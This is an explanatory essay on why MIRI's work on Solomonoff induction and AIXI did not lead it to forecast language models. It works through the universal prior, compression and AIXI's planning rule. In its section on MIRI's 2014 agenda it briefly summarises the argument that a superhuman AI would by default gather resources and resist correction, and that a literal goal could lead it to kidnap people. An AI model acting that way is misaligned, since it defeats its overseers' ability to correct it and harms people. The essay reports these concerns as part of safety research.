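# Why MIRI's theory of ideal prediction did not lead it to expect language models

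## The question and its background

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. For much of the 2010s, its researchers used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would learn and act, often with unlimited computing power, and hoped the answer would later help people design safe machines. Two of the ideals they started from, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, center on prediction, though no real computer can run either. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of data by weighing every computer program that could have produced it. AIXI is an agent that uses a predictor of that type to plan its actions.

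The AI systems that became powerful in the following years also grew out of prediction, though of a far more practical kind. They are language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict text. MIRI did not name such systems as a likely route to powerful AI in its research agendas of 2014 and 2016. This seems odd, because an organisation with a theory of perfect prediction seems well placed to guess that improving predictors would lead to powerful AI. Why did MIRI not make that guess, and did the theory give it grounds to?

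### MIRI and its 2014 agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, their original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. But Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, knew of in-depth public writing by the institute from as early as 2001 on the value alignment problem. This is the problem of giving a powerful AI goals that fit human interests. For several years the staff mainly wrote for the public and co-hosted the Singularity Summit, a conference. In 2013 the institute took its present name and moved to technical research.

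MIRI stayed small, with a budget of about $2 million a year when Open Philanthropy reviewed it. The reviewers had strong doubts about the research but recommended a grant of $500,000, partly because so few other people had worked on the subject for so long. One doubt concerned deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. People close to MIRI were therefore already discussing in 2016 the possibility that ordinary neural networks would lead to transformative AI first. Their concern was deep learning in general, which includes game-playing and image-recognition systems as well as language models.

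The theoretical work followed an agenda that MIRI released in December 2014, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that a machine much smarter than people would by default have reasons to gather resources and resist correction, since more resources help with almost any goal. They split the work of preventing this into three parts. The first, highly reliable agent designs, is about how to build a system that dependably pursues whatever goals its makers give it. The second, error tolerance, is about how to build systems that let their programmers correct them, on the assumption that early versions will contain mistakes. The third, value specification, is about getting the goals right. For example, a machine with the bare goal of curing cancer might kidnap test subjects, because the people who wrote the goal took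 for granted that it would not.

Most of the problems that looked ready for work fell under reliable agent designs, which Soares and Fallenstein divided into four topics:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a physical world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** what makes one available action the best, given a description of the world and a set of preferences.
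- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason well about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection** (after the writer Vernor Vinge): how an agent can reason reliably about agents smarter than itself.

The agenda was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed it in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, according to the institute's *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

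The 2014 document discusses agents throughout. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and a program that only assigns probabilities to the next word does not obviously fit that description.

### Sequence predictors and language models

A sequence predictor takes the symbols so far and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. After the words "the cat sat on the", a good predictor of English gives "mat" a fairly high probability and "treaty" almost none. A program can use the predictor to write text by drawing the next word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. If the text ends in a question and the predictor rates the correct answer as the most likely continuation, the program will usually print that answer.

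A language model is a sequence predictor for text. Today's language models are large neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. The symbols they predict are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers first set the weights by self-supervised pretraining, in which they train the network to predict parts of raw data from other parts. For a language model, they usually feed in a stretch of text and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each step is the next token in the text.

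The method does not require human language. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next symbol in records of human chess games, which used four symbols per move from a vocabulary of 81. At this stage the networks were given only the moves, with no commentary on which ones were good. Any legal sequence of moves leads to exactly one position, so a network can hardly predict the next move well without keeping some track of the position, although the board never appears in the data.

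Prediction is only the first stage of training a current system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers follow pretraining with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones). It also says that since January 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 says the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the training corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text and includes prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning.

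This second stage complicates the claim that language models became the route to powerful AI. After heavy reinforcement learning, a network still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a human text would continue. Reinforcement learning for language still starts from a pretrained model because, as Shen and colleagues point out, there are so many possible texts that a network with random weights would at first almost never produce an answer that earns a reward. In their chess experiments, networks that predicted human games better beforehand also solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning could also bring out correct moves that the earlier network had almost never chosen.

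### Ideal reasoning, research problems and forecasts

The question about MIRI combines three kinds of claim. People support each with different kinds of argument, and each can be true even if the others are false.

A theory of ideal reasoning describes perfect learning or perfect choice, and mathematicians settle its claims by proof. A theorem about Solomonoff induction would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer, and it doesn't specify when anything will happen.

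Soares and Fallenstein wanted their research agenda to cover problems on which people could make progress at once and which few others were studying. The problems also had to matter for aligned systems in particular, not just for intelligent systems in general, and had to be ones that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because plenty of people already worked on it. A technique's absence from the agenda is therefore weak evidence that they expected little of it. Research on better text predictors would probably have been excluded because it didn't matter for alignment in particular, however much promise they saw in it.

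A forecast about architecture is a claim about which kind of system will first become powerful, such as "the first broadly capable AI will be a large neural network trained to predict text". Only events can confirm such a claim, and MIRI mostly declined to make them in its agendas. Its web introduction to the 2014 agenda said one reason to study formal foundations was that "little is known about the design or implementation details" of future superintelligent systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the second agenda, called the earlier one "more agnostic about when and how advanced AI will be developed".

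Real documents do not always keep the three separate. While explaining which problems could be left to machines, Soares and Fallenstein remarked that a capable automated engineer could contribute to natural language processing even if its own linguistic abilities were poor at first. In their example, engineering skill arrives before skill with language. Language models developed in the opposite order, producing fluent text before they could do dependable engineering. But the remark illustrates an argument about delegation, and it would be unfair to judge it as a considered forecast.

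MIRI had a theory of ideal reasoning but did not forecast that language models would succeed. To make that forecast from the theory, someone would also have had to believe that a real network could approximate the ideal well enough to be useful, that ordinary text held enough to learn from, and that this approach would outpace its rivals. The correctness of Solomonoff's mathematics does not settle whether anyone in 2014 had good reason to believe these things.

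The main events run as follows:

- **1964:** Ray Solomonoff publishes his theory of prediction, which rests on the universal prior, a weighting of all programs that favours short ones.
- **2000:** Marcus Hutter extends the theory from prediction to action with AIXI.
- **2006:** Hutter launches the Hutter Prize, which pays for better compression of a file of Wikipedia text.
- **2014:** MIRI releases its agenda on agent foundations in December.
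- **2016:** MIRI adds its agenda on machine learning.
- **2020:** OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model that can attempt many tasks from a description or a few examples in its input.

GPT-3 came less than six years after the first agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein had allowed that smarter-than-human AI might be decades away.

The Hutter Prize was Hutter's project, not MIRI's, so it does not show what MIRI believed about compression or text.

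The other caution is that predictors do appear at the edges of MIRI's work. The five results that MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy for review included Vadim Kosoy's draft "Optimal Predictors" and an unpublished result on logical induction. MIRI's research summary, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, describes logical induction as an algorithm that learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood in logical statements, often long before it has the resources to evaluate them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists among its eight topics the problem of training machine learning systems to imitate humans at difficult tasks.

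## Solomonoff induction and why prediction equals compression

Solomonoff induction is meant for data of unknown origin, such as the digits 1, 0, 1, 0. They might come from a rule that alternates forever, so that a 1 comes next, or from four coin tosses, so that either digit could. Logic alone doesn't determine which explanation is right. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) presents Solomonoff's weighting of programs, which favours short ones, as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest.

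### The universal prior

The definition starts from a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other computer once it has read a suitable piece of code. It reads its program one bit at a time, writes its output one bit at a time, and cannot erase what it has written. A machine can be capable of printing every string without being universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a machine that only copies its input. It needs an input of a thousand zeros to print a thousand zeros, whereas a universal computer can print them with a short loop.

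Now suppose that someone flips a fair coin to choose each bit of the program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output then begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that random flips spell out p, since each flip has one chance in two of matching. Every extra bit halves the program's weight. If many programs print a string, each of them adds to the string's total. To prevent double counting, the sum includes only "minimal" programs, which are those the machine had to read in full before it finished x. Because the output only has to begin with x, most programs in the sum also print something after x, which serves as a prediction of what follows.

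The shortest program usually contributes the most to M(x). Its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string, K(x), and M(x) is always at least 2^(−K(x)). A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

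To predict, one divides two values of M. The probability that a 1 comes next is

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 means the string x followed by a 1. The bottom of the fraction is the total weight of the programs that agree with the data up to now. The top is the weight of those among them that go on to print a 1. A program that contradicts the data drops out of both. There is one blemish, which Hutter regards as correctable. Some programs print x and then fall silent forever, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one.

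### A worked case with three programs

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how it behaves. Imagine a machine with only these programs:

- A two-bit program that copies the rest of its random input to the output. It behaves like a fair coin, and its weight is 1/4.
- A three-bit program that prints ones forever, with weight 1/8.
- A four-bit program that alternates, starting with 1, with weight 1/16.

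Suppose the data are 1010. The coin program prints this only if its next four random bits are 1010, which has a probability of 1/16, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64. The all-ones program contributes nothing, because the second symbol is 0. The alternating program prints 1010 with certainty, so it contributes its full 1/16, or 4/64. It now has 4/5 of the total weight of 5/64, though it started with a quarter of the coin program's weight. It is certain to print 1 next, and the coin program prints 1 half the time, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.9.

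The three weights add up to 7/16. Dividing each by this total gives starting shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which makes the mixture an ordinary set of probabilities and allows each prediction to be scored exactly. The score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit for a symbol that had probability 1/2 and zero for a symbol that had probability 1.

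| Next symbol | Probability the mixture gave it | Log loss in bits | Share of coin / all ones / alternating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 |
| 0 | 2/5 | 1.32 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| 0 | 5/6 | 0.26 | 1/5, 0, 4/5 |

The mixture encodes the whole string in about 2.5 bits, compared with 4 bits for a predictor that treats every symbol as a coin toss. The mixture does worse than that predictor on 0110, which only the coin program fits. It needs 4.8 bits, because some of its initial probability was on two rules that turned out to be wrong.

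That loss is bounded, because the probability a mixture gives to a string is a sum that includes, for each predictor, the predictor's weight times the probability it gives the string. The mixture's probability is therefore at least as large as any one of these terms. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) states the resulting theorem that, on any string, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most minus the logarithm of the predictor's starting weight. In the toy case the alternating rule starts with weight 1/7, so the mixture's total log loss on an alternating string is at most 2.8 bits, even if the string has a million symbols. The universal prior's weights come from program lengths, so its log loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most the length of the code that makes the universal machine simulate that predictor.

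### How quickly the predictions improve

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the predictions also approach the truth, provided that the data come from a computable source. A computable source may be random. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time is one, because a program can calculate the probabilities, though not the tosses. Write μ for the true source and K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Hutter gives the result in this form:

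Σ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to an additive constant

The left side takes the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of a 0 at each step, averages it over the sequences the source might produce, and adds up these averages over infinitely many steps. The right side is finite, about 0.35 times the complexity of the source. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the right side is about 347, ignoring the constant. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average such errors can occur at no more than about 35,000 steps in the whole infinite sequence.

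The proof is short when the sequence follows a fixed rule with no randomness. If M gives probability a to the symbol that comes next, the error is 1 − a, and its square is at most −½ ln a for any a between 0 and 1. Summing both sides over all steps turns the right side into −½ times the logarithm of the product of all the probabilities, because logarithms turn products into sums. That product is M of the entire sequence, which is at least 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The total squared error is therefore at most ½ ln 2 · K. In the toy case the squared errors for 1010 add up to 0.53, and by the same argument they would stay below 0.98 if the alternation went on forever.

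The theorem limits the total error but does not specify when the errors will occur. For simple sequences, they occur early. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that convergence is particularly fast for an endless run of ones, whose complexity is very small. For a complex source such as English text, the bound allows a long period of poor predictions.

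Hutter also proved a bound on the loss from acting on the predictions. The average loss per decision approaches that of someone who knows the true source, and the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions. This holds when the decisions do not influence the data. AIXI plans actions that do influence the data, so it needs a separate theory. From these results, Hutter concluded that, "ignoring computational issues", sequence prediction had a universal solution.

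### From probabilities to shorter files

The 2.5 bits in the toy case measure how well the predictor did, and they are also very nearly the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding connects the two by turning any predictor into a compressor.

Sender and receiver first agree on a predictor. The sender then divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the first symbol. With the toy mixture, the part from 0 to 2/7 stands for a 0 and the part from 2/7 to 1 stands for a 1. The first symbol of 1010 is a 1, so the sender keeps the upper part and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the second symbol. After four rounds, the remaining interval runs from about 0.357 to 0.536. Its width is 5/28, which is the probability the mixture gives to 1010.

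The sender now needs a short binary number that picks out this stretch. The bits 011 stand for every binary fraction that begins with 0.011. These fractions run from 0.375 to 0.5 and all lie inside the stretch, so the sender transmits 011. The receiver makes the same predictions, finds that the number lies in the part that stands for a 1, divides that part in the same way, and continues until it has recovered all four symbols. The message takes three bits instead of four, which is the log loss of 2.5 rounded up.

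Wider stretches take fewer bits to locate, so strings to which the predictor gave high probability get short codes. Rounding adds little to the code's length because it happens once per file, not once per symbol. A thousand alternating symbols have a log loss of 2.8 bits under the toy mixture and would fit into three or four bits.

Any lossless compressor can also be used as a predictor, even if it wasn't designed as one, provided that no code word is the beginning of another. If L is the length in bits of a string's code word, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the values of 2^(−L) for all strings add up to at most 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Suppose a compressor needs 20 bits for a certain text followed by a 1, and 23 bits for the same text followed by a 0. The code that is three bits shorter implies a probability eight times as high, so the compressor has in effect predicted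 a 1 with probability 8/9.

Anyone who can predict data better can therefore compress it better, and vice versa. The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* illustrates this with a thousand digits that begin 14159. Someone who recognises the decimals of π can compress them into a short program that calculates π and use the same program to predict the next digit, while someone who sees no pattern can do neither.

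The universal prior M gives a string x a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, so its log loss on x is at most K(x) bits. Combined with arithmetic coding, M would be an optimal compressor in the sense that any ordinary compressor could beat it only by a fixed number of bits. That number is at most about the length of the code that makes the universal machine simulate the ordinary compressor.

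### Counting the size of the model

A receiver can decode the three-bit message only if they already have the toy mixture. Otherwise the sender must also describe the mixture, and for a string of four symbols that description would take far more bits than the mixture saves. The meaning of a compression result therefore depends heavily on whether the description is counted.

A two-part code counts it. The first part describes a model, and the second part gives the data with the help of that model, which amounts to listing whatever the model failed to predict. The total length is

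size of the model + log₂ (1 / probability of the data under the model)

The FAQ describes two bad choices of model. One gives the file a probability of 1, which shrinks the second part to nothing, but the model then has to contain the entire file. The other treats all files of that length as equally likely. It takes almost no space to describe, but it compresses nothing. A useful model lies in between, and the one that minimises the total length leads to the best predictions of future data. This is called the minimum description length principle.

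In the toy case, a two-part code for 1010 could name the alternating rule in 2.8 bits with no further data, or name the coin in 0.8 bits and add 4 bits of data. The shorter of these takes 2.8 bits, while the mixture needs only 2.5 because it adds up the contributions of both explanations instead of picking one. Solomonoff induction has this small advantage over any two-part code that uses the same weights.

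Researchers usually judge language models by perplexity, which leaves out the model's size. Perplexity is log loss in another form, and it corresponds to the length of a code for a receiver who already has the trained network. Pretraining a network to predict text in effect shortens this code. But the trained weights can take up more space than the text, and in that case low perplexity is not evidence of compression in the two-part sense, which counts the model as well as the encoded text.

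The sender can account for the network's size without sending its weights by starting from an untrained network, whose code is short, and training it on the text while compressing. At each step the network predicts the next piece, the sender encodes that piece using the prediction, and the network then trains on it. The receiver repeats exactly the same training on the pieces it has already decoded, so both always have the same network and the sender never has to transmit it. The early pieces take more bits to encode because the network has learned almost nothing when it predicts them. Memorising the text doesn't help under this scheme, because the network predicts each piece before training on it.

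### What the theory leaves open

No program can compute M. Evaluating the sum requires knowing which programs eventually print x, but some programs run on without printing anything or giving any sign of whether they ever will. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in general. One can run all programs side by side and add each one's weight when it prints x. The running total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. Predictions are harder still to compute, because each is a ratio of two such totals. Sterkenburg explains that estimates of this ratio eventually settle on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) places the theory within a standard ranking of uncomputable problems.

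Every predictor that anyone can build will fail to learn some computable patterns, so no computable substitute can keep the full guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument showing this in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol, forever. A predictor that used the rule generating the sequence would lose none.

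The value of M also depends on the choice of universal computer. Two universal computers can imitate each other, so their priors differ by at most a constant factor. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field have treated the choice as largely insignificant, since they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This is reasonable for long data, but the constant can dominate predictions from short data. Suppose that on some awkward machine the alternating rule needed 40 bits and the coin still needed two. The alternating rule would then match the coin's weight only after 38 symbols, and until then the predictor would give more weight to the coin even if the data alternated perfectly. Young points out that a bad enough choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

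Running time is not part of the definition, so a program that takes a billion years to print x counts as much as an equally short one that takes a second. The theory also has no learning algorithm. It assumes that the weight of every program is available and updates all of them at once, while a practical system has to search for good programs among an astronomical number of bad ones. These omissions were probably a bigger obstacle than uncomputability for anyone in MIRI's position who hoped to learn from the theory which machines would become powerful first. Neural networks, hand-written rules and automated program search are all attempts to find good predictors with limited time, and the universal prior does not rank them.

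Solomonoff induction reads one long sequence, whereas developers train a language model on a large collection of separate texts. One could join the texts into a single sequence, but Young warns that their order would then become part of the data, and the predictor might find patterns in the order that have nothing to do with the texts. Young instead puts weights on universal machines as well as on programs, and updates these weights after each text. The resulting predictors are still Solomonoff predictors, and Young proved that their average excess error per text falls to zero as the collection grows. This method is an idealized version of language model training, but like the original Solomonoff induction, it is uncomputable.

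### Doubts about approximation, and a defence

To use the theory, one has to replace M with something computable, often by limiting how many steps each program may run. As the limit rises, the result approaches M, so supporters call Solomonoff induction a gold standard that practical methods can approach even if they never reach it.

Philosophers have objected that two defenses of Solomonoff induction conflict. When critics complain that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, supporters answer that predictors based on different machines come to agree in the long run, with probability one, if the source is computable. They answer the complaint that M is uncomputable by recommending an approximation. But the guarantee of agreement covers only the uncomputable predictors, not their approximations. Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence,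 which a different computable predictor may handle perfectly well. If the world produces such a sequence, the two can disagree forever.

Sterkenburg discusses this dilemma and also questions the use of Solomonoff induction to explain or guide machine learning. He argues that "approximation" is too loose a term to mean much here, because for any computable learning method, one can construct a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation of M. If one neural network approximates Solomonoff induction in this sense, so does every rival network. The advice to approximate M is also of little use, because an engineer would still not know which approximations will do well within the time available, and any approximation loses the property that made M attractive, its success on all computable sources.

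Sterkenburg is also unconvinced that the theory supports Occam's razor. M is reliable because it gives positive weight to every predictor in a very large class. The proof of convergence needs these weights to be positive but does not need them to favour short programs, though the weights do affect how large the errors can be. Also, any set of probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, namely one that gives likely strings short names. He would prefer researchers to ask which assumptions a particular learning method makes and what data they suit.

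Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland published a defence in September 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They agree that no learner can do without assumptions. Their example uses functions that turn each of the whole numbers 0 to 18 into one of those same numbers. Someone learns that a function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to say what it turns 0 into. About 288 quintillion functions fit these facts, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers. The rule "leave every number as it is" gives 0, and a certain cubic formula that fits just as well gives 9. Past experience with other functions cannot settle which answer is right, because using it means assuming that the next function will resemble the earlier ones, which is another guess of the same kind.

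They address the problem of language by measuring simplicity relative to what a learner has available, rather than treating it as an absolute quality. The text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of characters to write out, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with one short command. So they give the universal machine access to a store of everything the learner already knows, which may include programming languages, software and old data, and they weight programs by their length given that store. If a better machine is available to the learner, a program that imitates it will be in the store and will take only a few bits to call.

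They then prove a bound on the log loss of this predictor. A rival predictor can do better by more than a constant only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. A program with next year's football results written into it would predict them much better, but nobody can write that program now. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that although the ideal predictor may fail, no realistic alternative would do much better.

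This is a good answer to the complaint about choosing a machine, but a weaker one to the objections about approximation. What a learner has access to is largely a matter of fact, so a gruesome machine that makes simple rules long is no longer as good a choice as any other. But the new predictor is as uncomputable as the old one, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every computable predictor can do infinitely worse than some rival that takes about the same time to run. They set aside the trade-off between computing time and the amount of data a learner needs. They say that general AI systems can aim for their bound when the systems have far more computing power than the rival, and think that today's leading systems roughly approximate universal induction. Sterkenburg's question of which approximation to prefer under a given budget is still open.

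They illustrate the gap with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A researcher today can download one with a short command. The design looks out of reach from 1960, but they suggest that with infinite computation to search for good predictors, "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer". They leave open how much of the design follows from the task of predicting language and how much is historical accident.

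## How AIXI turns a predictor into an agent

Solomonoff induction suits problems like weather forecasting, where the forecast does not affect the weather. But a chess player's moves affect what the opponent does next, and even a player who knew what would follow each possible move would still have to choose one. Hutter wrote that game playing and similar problems "cannot be reduced to induction systems". His agent AIXI handles them by combining a version of Solomonoff's predictor with a rule for choosing actions.

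### The action rule

At each step, AIXI outputs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's only aim is to maximize its total reward up to some final step m, called the horizon.

AIXI starts without knowing what its environment is, so it considers every program that could be the environment. Each such program reads the actions taken so far and prints the observations and rewards that follow from them. At step t, AIXI takes the action

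arg max(a_t) Σ(e_t) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_t + … + r_m] · w

where w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that print e_1 … e_m when given the actions a_1 … a_m

Here a_t is the action at step t, r_t is the reward, e_t is the observation and reward together, and ℓ(q) is again the length of program q.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The weight w belongs to one complete course of events, which consists of the history so far and one possible continuation up to the horizon. Short programs add the most to w, as in the universal prior. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that conflict with the history, as Hutter notes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). The expression in square brackets adds up the future rewards in that course of events. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the action with the highest average. The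 two alternate because AIXI will see the result of each action before choosing the next.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) calls the weighted sum over programs "learning" and the alternating search "planning". The learning part is the predictor. It gives the probabilities of what would follow any list of actions, but it does not rate any action as better than another.

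For example, suppose AIXI has one action left and two hypotheses about its environment remain, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Action | Reward if the first hypothesis is true (0.8) | Reward if the second is true (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 2 |

AIXI picks B, although B will probably yield no reward. If B's reward under the second hypothesis were 3 instead of 10, its expected reward would be 0.6 and AIXI would pick A. The predictor's weights are the same in both cases, so the choice must also depend on the rewards and the rule for comparing them.

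AIXI's choice also depends on how many steps remain. In a modified version of the example, A always gives a reward of 1, while B gives 4 under the second hypothesis and nothing under the first. With one step left, AIXI chooses A, because B gives only 0.8 on average. With two steps left, it tries B first. This gives 0.8 on average and reveals which hypothesis is true, so AIXI can then choose the better action, for an average of 1.6. The total is 2.4, compared with 2 for choosing A twice. AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, without a separate rule for exploration. Sequence prediction involves no such trade-off, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

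### Why acting is harder than predicting

Hutter showed how to treat prediction as a special case of AIXI's task, in which each action is a guess at the next bit of a sequence and each correct guess earns a reward of 1. If a program of K bits can print the sequence, the number of errors Solomonoff's predictor makes is at most roughly proportional to K. For AIXI, Hutter could prove only a limit of about 2^K, and only for a version that looks one step ahead. When K is 20, that limit is about a million errors instead of a few dozen. He suspected that AIXI did much better than this, but he could not prove it.

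In other environments the large number is unavoidable. One of Hutter's examples works like a safe that only one of a million combinations opens. Twenty bits are enough to write down the right combination. But while a sequence predictor learns the right answer after every mistake, a failed attempt on the safe rules out only one combination, so any agent may need close to a million attempts.

Some mistakes are also permanent. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in, so no agent can do well in both. Hutter therefore proved a weaker property for AIXI, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment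 and better in at least one. He expected AIXI to be optimal in a stronger sense but did not prove it.

Even the choice of horizon causes problems. Suppose an agent gets reward only on days off, and the number of days off it earns is the square of the number of days it has worked, so 10 days of work earn 100 days off. With a finite life, the best plan is to work for a while and then stop. But if the horizon is infinite, working one more day always earns a longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and gets no reward.

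Unlike prediction, action therefore raised important open questions even with unlimited computing power. A theorist who learned the subject this way had a good reason to work on agents, but that reason came from gaps in the mathematics and had little to do with which machines engineers would get working first.

### Scoring agents by reward

Hutter and Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, also used this framework to define intelligence. After surveying definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had already proposed it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they called it fairly mainstream. Their mathematical version is

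Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments get more weight. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that a single environment with very large rewards cannot outweigh the rest.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it excels only at chess, which is complex enough to carry little weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

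Planning further ahead can raise an agent's score even when its knowledge stays the same. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger reward. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

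AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, since it maximises expected reward under the same weighting of environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence in this sense, and describes its predictor as a "world model" for planning.

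### What the definition implies about predictors

A system that only assigns probabilities takes no actions, so it has no score. Legg and Hutter accepted that something without a goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but thought its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes a related objection to equating intelligence with prediction. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under the predictive definition. A weather forecasting system would also count as intelligent. Chen's own definition combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions.

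On this view, a predictor is one component of an agent. The entry *AIXI* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, puts Solomonoff induction "at the core" of the agent, which then searches for the best strategy. Language has no special place here either. Hutter expected AIXI to learn language processing from scratch, along with image processing and other practical skills. Someone who thinks about AI this way will naturally focus on what a predictor would do inside an agent, and may not ask what it could do alone.

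But a predictor can also count as an agent. Imagine a predictor trained on a huge number of conversations in which engineers, doctors and other experts answer questions. A few lines of code print its likely continuation of whatever a user types. The user asks how to strengthen a bridge and follows the printed advice, and the bridge holds. The answer has changed the world, so it is an action in Legg and Hutter's framework. They define an agent as any rule that gives probabilities for the next action from the history so far, and a sequence predictor has this form if its symbols are treated as actions. They also say they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. The predictor and its few lines of code therefore count as an agent, and nothing in the definition prevents it from scoring well.

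One could object that a predictor lacks AIXI's planner, but the opposing view is that good enough prediction already involves planning. To predict a chess master's next move reliably, a system has to work out much of what the master works out. If an expert would answer a question with a ten-step plan, a system that can predict the whole answer can also produce the plan.

Legg and Hutter came close to this view when they discussed a proposal to test machines by how well they compress text. They reasoned that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well would know which replies a human was likely to give, and could therefore pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. But they also reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose AI. The philosopher of mind David Gamez goes further and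 treats predictive ability in AI systems as equivalent to the ability to achieve goals. Chen, who discusses Gamez's argument, finds this plausible for a system built for one goal, whose output can be read as a prediction, but doubts that it holds for a system with many goals.

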